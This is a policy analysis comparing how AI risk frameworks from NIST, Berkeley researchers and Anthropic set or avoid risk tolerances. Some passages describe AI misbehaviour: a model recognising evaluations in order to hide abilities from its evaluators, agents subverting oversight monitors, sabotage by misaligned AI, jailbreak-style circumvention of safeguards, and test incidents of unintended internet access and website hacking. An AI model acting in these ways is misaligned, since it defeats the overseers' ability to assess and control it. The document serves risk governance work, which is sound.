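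Survey participants shared the Frontier Model Forum's doubts about estimation, agreeing that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate (an average score of 1.23). But they agreed almost as strongly that the limitations of model tests are a problem for capability thresholds (1.21). The average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment. Participants also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). This is a serious gap because the survey defines a capability threshold as a combination of a capability and adequate safeguards.

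The survey has limits as evidence. It did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suggested to participants that they are. Schuett was also an author of the 2024 paper whose proposal some of the survey's statements reflect, although support for that proposal was moderate. Opinions may have shifted since 2024 as companies gained experience with their frameworks and researchers published risk models.

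Respondents agreed much more on who should set the thresholds. They gave the lowest score in the survey (−1.43) to the idea that AI companies should do so alone, and one of the highest (1.54) to the concern that conflicts of interest can influence the process. They also strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold (1.44). This would be easy with estimates as uncertain as those for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a company could choose a low but defensible figure for the number of attackers and stay below its own threshold.

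## Proposals to state tolerances within the AI RMF

Map 1.5 calls for a written risk tolerance, and three documents are meant to help developers of general-purpose models write one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote two of them, and NIST drafted the third. Each goes further than the AI RMF, but none specifies how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer has to stop.

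### The Berkeley profile

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular technology or use. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a profile for developers of large, state-of-the-art models, with added guidance under many of the AI RMF's subcategories. Version 1.1, from January 2025, appears to be the latest edition. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the same group, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, published a separate profile in February 2026 for AI agents, which can act with little supervision.

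Setting a tolerance is one of nine steps that Barrett and colleagues treat as minimum expectations. Under Map 1.5, they ask developers to set "unacceptable-risk thresholds" that rule out any "substantial probability of inadequately mitigated significant, severe, or catastrophic outcomes". The thresholds may be numbers, descriptions or both. Developers should base them on both their own risk tolerance and "broadly recognized notions" of what is unacceptable to users, affected communities, society and the planet. The second basis is important because the AI RMF ties a tolerance mainly to the organization and its objectives.

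The broadly recognized notions are fairly vague. Barrett and colleagues cite the AI RMF's rule that development should cease when "catastrophic risks are present". They also cite NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, whose condition that "large-scale risks could occur" is even harder to apply, since such a risk could occur with almost any capable model. Their third source, a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights.

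The profile is more useful on when to apply a tolerance. Under Manage 1.1, developers should check or update the priority steps, including the tolerance, whenever they make a go/no-go decision on a major stage or investment. A company that did this would check its tolerance before a release and also before an expensive training run, when stopping is still relatively cheap.

In the profile's own example of a threshold, a developer could decide not to develop or deploy any AI agent that can cause physical or psychological harm and has a "substantial chance of not correctly following human intentions", if the developer cannot adequately prevent or detect such failures. Suppose a company builds an office agent that writes persuasive emails. In 1,000 realistic tests, the agent departs from its instructions 8 times, and the company's monitoring catches 95% of departures. The chance of an uncaught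 departure is then 0.04% per task, which few people would call substantial. But if customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the company should expect about 400 uncaught departures daily. If one in 10,000 of those seriously harms someone, that is about 15 people a year.

Two employees could reach opposite conclusions from these results, because the guideline does not specify whether "substantial" is measured per task, per user or per year of use. The company would have to add its own limit, such as one serious injury a year across all uses. The general guideline has a similar problem because it applies "substantial" to both significant and catastrophic outcomes, although a sensible tolerance would allow a much lower probability of catastrophe.

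The profile therefore only partly answers the five questions. It lists kinds of harm, such as misuse for weapons, damage to democratic processes and loss of control over an AI system, but does not say how large a harm must be to cross a threshold. It states likelihood only in words. It counts the risk that remains after safeguards, as Measure 2.6 requires, and calls for withholding development or deployment if a threshold is crossed. Its guidance on tolerances gives no baseline and does not discuss who could waive a threshold.

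Counting safeguards also assumes that they work. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the newer agent profile identifies risks such as agents subverting oversight, then proposes controls that depend on those risks not occurring. In the office example, the 95% detection rate would mean little if the agent could avoid the monitoring. For models that might have unknown abilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest a "margin of safety" between the worst plausible failures and the threshold, but they leave its size to the developer.

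### Thresholds for intolerable risks

A month later, five of the profile's authors proposed more specific limits in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), written partly in response to the Seoul commitments. The paper observes that capability tests do not necessarily replace risk estimates, but instead "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways". In other words, a company with a capability threshold has accepted some level of risk, even if it does not know what that level is.

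An early draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshops in late 2024, the researchers added harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination and job losses. The final version has eight categories.

| Risk category | Proposed threshold, in brief | Mainly stated as |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack | Capability |
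| Cyberattacks | It can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, advances attackers' methods faster than defenses, or exposes new kinds of targets | Capability and its effects |
| Autonomy | It can copy itself, do open-ended research that contributes to improving AI models, greatly speed up sensitive research, or help develop lethal autonomous weapons | Capability |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud more effective than current techniques do, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm | Capability and harm |
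| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety | Capability |
| Toxic content | It produces illegal content on request, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations | Behavior and harm |
| Discrimination | Its measured bias exceeds industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes | Test results and harm |
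| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups in poverty | Capability and harm |

None of these thresholds sets a limit on how likely a harm may be. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding an explicit tolerance and estimates of likelihood. Their sample wording uses placeholders instead of numbers. One example describes a model that speeds up machine learning research by "y%", with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control of it.

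Several of the thresholds also refer to harm that has already happened. A developer can't know before release whether its model's output will incite large-scale violence, so it could not use that threshold to decide whether to release it. The researchers want policies that prevent intolerable harms instead of responding to them. For discrimination and job losses, a developer would need an earlier warning sign that it could measure during testing or a limited release.

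The proposal is most precise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers often test for this danger with an uplift study, in which some participants plan an attack using only the internet and others also have the model. Experts then rate the plans. Raman and colleagues would treat the risk as intolerable if the model raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. If the experts rate plans for accuracy or completeness, the same 25-point limit applies. If the study compares novices with experts, the limit is half the gap between them, provided that this is at least 10 points.

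A developer can check these figures before release, but they limit how much a model helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Suppose an attack has six stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. A model that raised the chance at each stage to 74% would stay just under the 25-point limit every time, but the chance of passing all six would rise to 0.74⁶, or about 16%, which is more than ten times as high. The overall increase of about 15 percentage points would also be under 25.

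If someone attempted such an attack once every five years, this model would lead to one additional successful attack about every 34 years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people the attack would kill. The threshold does not account for the death toll or the number of attempts, and the researchers do not derive it from an acceptable number of attacks. They note that 25 points roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had used in its tests.

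The researchers give several reasons for leaving a margin of safety. Risk estimates are uncertain, and tests may not reveal everything a model can do. Users can often get around safeguards with carefully worded prompts or remove them with further training. If the developer has published the weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Cheaper computing will let more people extend a model's abilities after its release. The researchers therefore place the limit at "substantial" help with an attack, below the "severe" level at which a novice performs like an expert. For autonomy, they want the limit several levels below the one at which a model can copy itself.

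But a margin can be too wide. If any measurable effect counted as intolerable, a developer would have a reason to run less sensitive tests. Raman and colleagues want small effects to prompt further testing instead of a halt. They also address statistical uncertainty. If a study finds an average increase of 18 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 28, the developer should run a larger study before concluding that the model passes, because the range extends above 25.

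The researchers think some of the proposed thresholds should ignore safeguards altogether, because safeguards were so unreliable when they wrote. This is stricter than Measure 2.6, which compares the tolerance with residual risk. It makes sense for a model with published weights, since anyone can remove its safeguards. It is harder to defend for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the thresholds would ignore monitoring and access limits that could reduce the risk considerably.

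Raman and colleagues are clearer than most about baselines. They accept comparisons with web searches and suggest adding textbooks and technical documents that are not available online. They oppose relying on a comparison with other AI models, because each release would then become part of the baseline for the next, and total risk could grow without any single model crossing the limit. Their proposal would rule out the reasoning in the earlier worked example, where a new model passed without safeguards because a rival's model was almost as dangerous.

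The threshold for deception shows how indirectly a measurable quantity can relate to a harm. Methods for detecting deception directly were immature, so the researchers propose testing whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use. A model that guesses will be right half the time on average. If the model is right at least 60% of the time, they propose that the developer stop scaling it up unless there is strong evidence that the model's goals match its developers' intentions. The test would need many questions, because a model that guessed on 20 would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

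Recognizing a test is also only the first of several steps toward harm. The model would then have to use that knowledge to hide a dangerous ability, the developer would have to release the model, and someone would have to misuse it. Raman and colleagues have little confidence in the 60% figure, partly because a deceptive model could give random answers to these questions too.

They are firmer about how to respond to an intolerable risk because they think no benefit could justify one, which would leave little room for a waiver. But they also write that crossing some of their thresholds should lead only to stronger risk management, and they don't specify in their list which thresholds call for a halt.

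### NIST's two drafts on misuse

NIST came close to requesting an explicit limit in July 2024, when its US AI Safety Institute released a first draft of the voluntary guidelines *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The guidelines concern deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety. In Practice 2.1 of the draft, the institute asked each organization to identify a level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable.

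The organization would start with a list of threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, for what task and with which of its capabilities. One profile might describe a criminal gang that uses a model to break into hospital networks. The organization would estimate how often such gangs might try, how much the model would help them and how much damage they could do. It would then set and document a risk threshold for that profile. Before training a more capable model, it would predict the risk from theft of the model, and adjust or halt development if that risk exceeded its tolerance. It would release a model only if the misuse risk was within its tolerance.

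This broadly matches the indirect approach in the previous section, except that NIST did not suggest a level for any threat. It also advised organizations to weigh benefits against risks when setting thresholds and to keep refining them, for example when expected benefits increase. A company could therefore raise its limit after learning how profitable a model was likely to be, which would defeat much of the purpose of setting a tolerance in advance.

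The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025) no longer asks organizations to identify an unacceptable level of risk. Practice 2.1 now asks them to match the capabilities they expect a model to have with appropriate safeguards. The draft says they should "consider the risk in the context of organizational risk tolerances" but does not ask them to define a threshold for each threat.

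Other changes also make the second draft less specific about acceptable risk. In the first draft, the margin of safety was a buffer between the estimated risk and the organization's tolerance. In the second, it is a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk in real use, so it corrects for errors in the estimate but does not define how much risk is acceptable. The title of Practice 5.3 changed from "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" to "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments". Organizations should still document why they judged a deployment's risks to be within their tolerances, but the second draft no longer explains how to set those tolerances.

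Practice 2.1 in the second draft closely resembles the if-then rules in companies' frameworks, since it links a capability to a set of safeguards. But both drafts give reasons to doubt that a capability can stand for a level of risk. NIST calls the relationship between a measured capability and its risk of harm "often unclear" in the first draft, and points out in the second that a model may help with only some of the tasks that lead to harm.

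Industry comments may have contributed to the change. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked NIST to recognize that methods for measuring misuse risk were limited, and suggested labeling practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft. Neither statement shows why NIST removed the request for a threshold, although doubts about measurement would be a plausible reason.

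The second draft is strongest on identifying harms, because its threat profiles are much more specific than a category such as "cyberattacks". NIST also tells organizations to assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The baseline is the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models, and Raman and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of comparison. The main text doesn't state what likelihood of harm is acceptable. NIST says an organization that can't adequately manage a risk should determine whether to modify or delay the deployment, but doesn't specify who makes that decision or who may override it.

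NIST accepted comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. By then, the government had rescinded Executive Order 14110, one of the directives on which NIST based the guidelines. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still calls the document a draft and describes the work as active as of August 2025. Developers can use the draft as a guide to assessing misuse, but it contains no official figure they can adopt as their tolerance.

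### Who may set the limit

A developer could object that outsiders have no authority to fill this gap, since the AI RMF leaves the choice of tolerance to the organization and nobody elected or appointed the Berkeley researchers. Outsiders may also know less than the developer about its model, and they do not bear the cost of a delayed release. Raman and colleagues do not claim such authority and present their work as a starting point for others' deliberations.

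But the developer's own authority is also limited. A company may decide how much of its own money and reputation to risk, because it would bear those losses itself, and the AI RMF's definition of risk tolerance fits that case well. The definition is a poor fit for an epidemic, because a company that sets a tolerance for one is accepting the risk on behalf of other people. Most of the people who died would have had no say in the company's tolerance and no share in its profits.

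The reply seems stronger than the objection. The Berkeley team's lack of authority is a good reason for its thresholds not to bind anyone, but it does not give a company the right to accept risks for the public. Someone who can act for the people exposed to those risks would have a better claim to that right. Raman and colleagues argue that industry alone should not set tolerances, and cite a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risks. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press by members of the Berkeley team, calls for mandatory standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk and that regulators can enforce.

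Regulators do not fully solve the problem either. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They take this as a reason not to leave tolerances to industry, but it also applies to a national regulator, which has no mandate from people abroad exposed to the same model. Governments would also need to build the expertise to check companies' claims. Still, a regulator answers to at least some of the people at risk and does not profit from the model's release.

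Where no public authority has set acceptance criteria, a developer that follows the AI RMF still has to choose a tolerance. Proposals from outsiders can serve as a public point of comparison. For example, a company that allows a 40-point increase in attackers' success could explain why it departs from the 25 points that Raman and colleagues propose. It could also consult affected communities before setting the figure, since Measure 1.3 already provides for such consultation in assessments. These steps would let people outside the company know what risk to their lives it was taking and object before the release, though neither step would amount to the public's consent.

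## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times. For more than two years, the company promised to keep the risk from its models below acceptable levels without specifying those levels. Since February 2026, it has published ratings of the risk that remains after safeguards, and it no longer promises to stop whenever that risk is too high.

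### Acceptable levels without a figure

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, restated Anthropic's original commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Capability thresholds determined when Anthropic needed stronger measures. For example, a model reached the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, one against misuse of the model and one against theft of its weights.

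Anthropic defined a capability threshold as a level of ability that would meaningfully increase risk if the existing safeguards stayed the same. The definition doesn't specify how large the risk would then be. The required safeguards were meant to bring the risk back to an acceptable level. In effect, Anthropic's tolerance was whatever risk a model above the CBRN-3 threshold still posed under the ASL-3 standards, and the policy contains no estimate of that risk. Anthropic said it had weighed risks against benefits and thought the safeguards were achievable with enough investment, but achievable safeguards can still leave too much risk.

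Some of the detailed rules needed a defined level of risk to work. Under the ASL-3 standard for misuse, staff had to specify in advance what evidence would show that a model was operating within "the accepted risk range", but the policy gave no range. They also had to test whether realistic attackers could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Anthropic set no pass mark for this test because the right one would depend partly on how well it monitored use and how fast it responded to breaches. This reason is fair, since a company that catches attackers quickly doesn't need refusals to be as strong, but Anthropic could still have set a limit on the combined risk.

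The policy was much clearer about consequences. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If it had not met the ASL-3 security standard, it would pause training any model at least as capable as the one that required the standard. In extreme cases, it would withdraw a model or delete the weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model and its safeguards passed, and had to inform the board before going ahead.

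Anthropic also revised its thresholds as its view of the dangers changed. Version 1.0 called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need those safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It had not derived the threshold from a level of risk, so the threshold did not show how much risk Anthropic accepted when it relaxed the rule.

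By early 2026, Anthropic was also having trouble telling whether a model had reached a threshold. The AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In a February 10 update, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

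### The argument from collective action

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every company that develops highly capable models. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, so the world could end up less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

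For misuse, whether a pause helps depends on how easily attackers can switch to another developer's model. Suppose four developers have equal numbers of users. Three have weak safeguards, and each of their models adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, while the fourth developer's model adds 0.05. The total is 0.65. If the fourth developer pauses by withdrawing its model, and all its users, including the attackers, move to the other three, the total rises to 0.8. If those attackers give up instead, it falls to 0.6.

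The argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside a company. A model can sabotage its developer's research only where the developer runs it, so a pause removes that danger whatever rivals do. The argument also depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, which any company can believe of itself. Anthropic's long-term answer is for third parties to decide which developers must defend the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

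Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF compares residual risk with a risk tolerance, while Anthropic's argument concerns whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped. By that argument, a company would have reason to go ahead even if it found that its model posed far too much risk, as long as it also found that stopping would not help.

### Four thresholds and a "strong argument"

Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has listed its capability thresholds in a table that sets out its own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and appears to be the latest, has four thresholds.

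| Threshold | When an AI system reaches it | What a developer should show, according to the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause harm of this kind |
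| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | It can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI | Neither users, malicious insiders nor the AI itself will be likely to cause catastrophic harm |

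Anthropic's plans are more modest than the recommendations. For non-novel weapons, it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendation. For automated research, it plans measures such as logging all critical AI development and analyzing the logs for security threats. It adds that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

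The threshold for novel weapons is more exact than anything in version 2.2. It concerns weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19, and its baseline for judging a model is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, it avoids the problem Raman and colleagues identified, in which each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

The recommendations now call for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, instead of listing required controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, because nobody can specify years ahead which controls will be enough. The change also brings the policy closer to the AI RMF in one respect, because an argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed directly addresses residual risk. That risk can remain high even when a company has installed every control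 on a list.

However, the word "significantly" leaves the limit unclear. Experts in the forecasting study described earlier put the baseline yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Suppose a model raised that risk to 0.4%. One reviewer could call the increase insignificant because it is a tenth of a percentage point, while another could call it significant because the risk has grown by a third and an extra 0.1% chance of such an epidemic is an expected loss of at least 100 lives a year. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment.

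### Residual risk, benefits and rivals

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its released models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. For each kind of threat, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems. It must also state whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

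These rules produce the assessment of residual risk that Measure 2.6 requires, but they do not set a tolerance to compare it with. Anthropic instead weighs risks against benefits in each case. The company judges both the risks and the benefits itself, and it may count its own contribution to safety research as a benefit. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

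When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the company considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make it harder to use a rival's behavior as an excuse, but they do not set a level of absolute risk at which the board and the trust would have to refuse approval.

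Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both limited to models that have reached the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay in the meantime.

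These promises do not cover the case that most concerns Anthropic. If Anthropic and two rivals all had models that could automate research, and one rival had poor safeguards, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and not every competitor would be careful. The promises also would not apply to a model that could help design a new pandemic weapon but had not reached the automated research threshold. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so. With a risk tolerance, outsiders would know when it had to pause. OpenAI's framework also has a clause on competitors.

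### The doubling test

The automated research threshold is hard to apply, and Anthropic has rewritten it twice since February 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of research.

The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the usual rate. Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

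Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. Researchers who are twice as productive do not necessarily make twice the progress, because research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time.

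The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate. Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI made a significant contribution was 10 points a year on some index of capability. Computing power then becomes scarce, and researchers without AI would manage only 4 points a year. With AI they still manage 10, which is two and a half times as fast as they would progress without it but no faster than before.

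Under version 3.4, this would not reach the threshold. Progress must be at least double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate sustained without it over at least three generations of models, and automation must plausibly account for much of the increase. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, progress may continue at a steady rate rather than speed up further.

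This reasoning is plausible, but it weakens the link between the threshold and what a model can do. If computing power became plentiful again in the example, researchers without AI would return to 10 points a year, and the same AI assistance would raise this to 25. The company would then have crossed the threshold without any change in its models' abilities. The test also depends on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which becomes harder to make as researchers rely more on AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

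The available measurements have not solved this problem. According to Webull, Anthropic reported in August that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than before.

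### What the 2026 reports conclude

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of the policy, it said that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it gives the overall ratings in words. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It repeated the new rating in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Fable 5.1 and attributed it to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

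It is hard to know how large this change was. The summary of Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had rated alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic then corrected to "very low" to match the body of the document (Anthropic, 2026). Because neither level was defined, a reader could not have worked out from the evidence which rating was the mistake.

The August report does contain a formula for misalignment risk. Anthropic considers three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each, it multiplies three factors and then adds up the results:

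risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

This has the form needed for comparison with a tolerance, but Anthropic mostly describes the factors in words. It considers severe, unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and thinks the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the second phrase means that 40% of the harm would remain, and "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, the risk is equivalent to a 1 in 250 chance of the full harm. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 10,000, the figure is 1 in 25,000. Both readings are consistent with Anthropic's wording, but only the second would fall within a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

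Much of the case rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning sabotage without leaving traces. If that is true, the absence of suspicious behavior is good evidence that a model is safe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. He points out that in one set of tests, the company's AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. He also argues that undetected misalignment is unlikely to be mitigated. Still, he agrees with the overall rating of "low", partly because he considers "very low" too confident.

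METR also questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Agreement on the rating is somewhat reassuring, but reviewers who all call the risk "low" may have different probabilities in mind, and they can't check the rating against a limit because Anthropic hasn't set one.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its filters for biological weapons were off. After Anthropic discovered the gap, the report also revised the company's February assessment of non-novel weapons for the worse, though the new rating was no higher than "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February assessment had relied on safeguards that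 were not operating for part of Anthropic's use.

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons to focus on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. Significant help that falls short of replacing an expert could still raise the chance of an attack, and the threshold alone does not specify how much of an increase Anthropic would accept.

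Low ratings do not automatically lead to release. Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It still uses the model internally and is not broadly slowing development. The policy requires Anthropic to justify going ahead by arguing that the benefits outweigh the risks, and the August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Neither the policy nor the ratings indicate how much larger the risks would have to be to change the decision.

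The position may have changed since August. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported on November 19, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy before its stock market listing.

### The dispute over the dropped promise

Critics have focused on the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He credits the company with announcing the change openly before it had to act on the old promise. In a follow-up post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because its standard is a strong argument and Anthropic can change the text at any time. The board must approve changes in consultation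 with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody outside the company's own governance has to approve them.

Anthropic's defenders argue that the old promises were a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made them, advocated for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy and prefers ambitious, nonbinding goals. In its own review, Anthropic concluded that the old policy had led to stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, but had not produced agreement on how much risk particular models pose, especially in biology.

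Nathan Calvin has criticized Anthropic for, among other things, ending its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In reply, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the company more broadly, listing decisions he considered costly, such as delaying the Mythos model and aggressively filtering biology requests. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, and the decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety. But they can't replace a risk tolerance, because outsiders learn about each decision only after the company has made it.

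The critics seem right that something valuable was lost, because employees, rivals and lawmakers could plan around a promise to pause, even one with a vague trigger. The difficulty of measuring capabilities is a good reason to revise a threshold, and the collective action problem is a reason to allow exceptions, but neither required Anthropic to leave the acceptable level of risk unstated. It could have published an absolute limit and the conditions under which it would exceed that limit because of a rival. The public would then know how much risk Anthropic considers acceptable and how far it had exceeded that level because of competition.

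### The five questions before and after

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Catastrophic harm from four kinds of weapon and from automated AI research, mostly without a scale | Catastrophic harm in four areas, with COVID-19 as the scale for novel weapons |
| How likely is too likely? | Above "acceptable levels", undefined | No limit for the company itself; "significantly more likely" in several of the recommendations |
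| Before or after safeguards? | Thresholds before; acceptable levels after | Thresholds before; Risk Reports after |
| Against what baseline? | "Other available tools" when testing safeguards against misuse | Absolute risk, with marginal risk as a possible reason to proceed; AI models of 2023 for novel weapons |
| What decision follows, and who may waive it? | Stronger safeguards, or a halt to deployment or training; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge compliance | A weighing of risks and benefits by the same two people, with board and trust approval if marginal risk is a major factor; a promised delay in two situations |

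The later policy is better on harm, safeguards and baselines, but weaker on decisions, because a high residual risk no longer commits Anthropic to stop. Neither version specifies what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Anthropic could partly address this by assigning ranges of yearly probabilities to "low" and "very low" and naming the rating at which it would halt. The ranges would be rough, but reviewers such as METR could then dispute a rating in terms that others could check.

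## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI puts a number on how large a harm must be to fall under its framework, which Anthropic mostly does not do. OpenAI gives no number for how likely such a harm may be. It released a trial version of the framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at version 2's highest level for the first time and began releasing the model two days later.

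### Severe harm and the tracked categories

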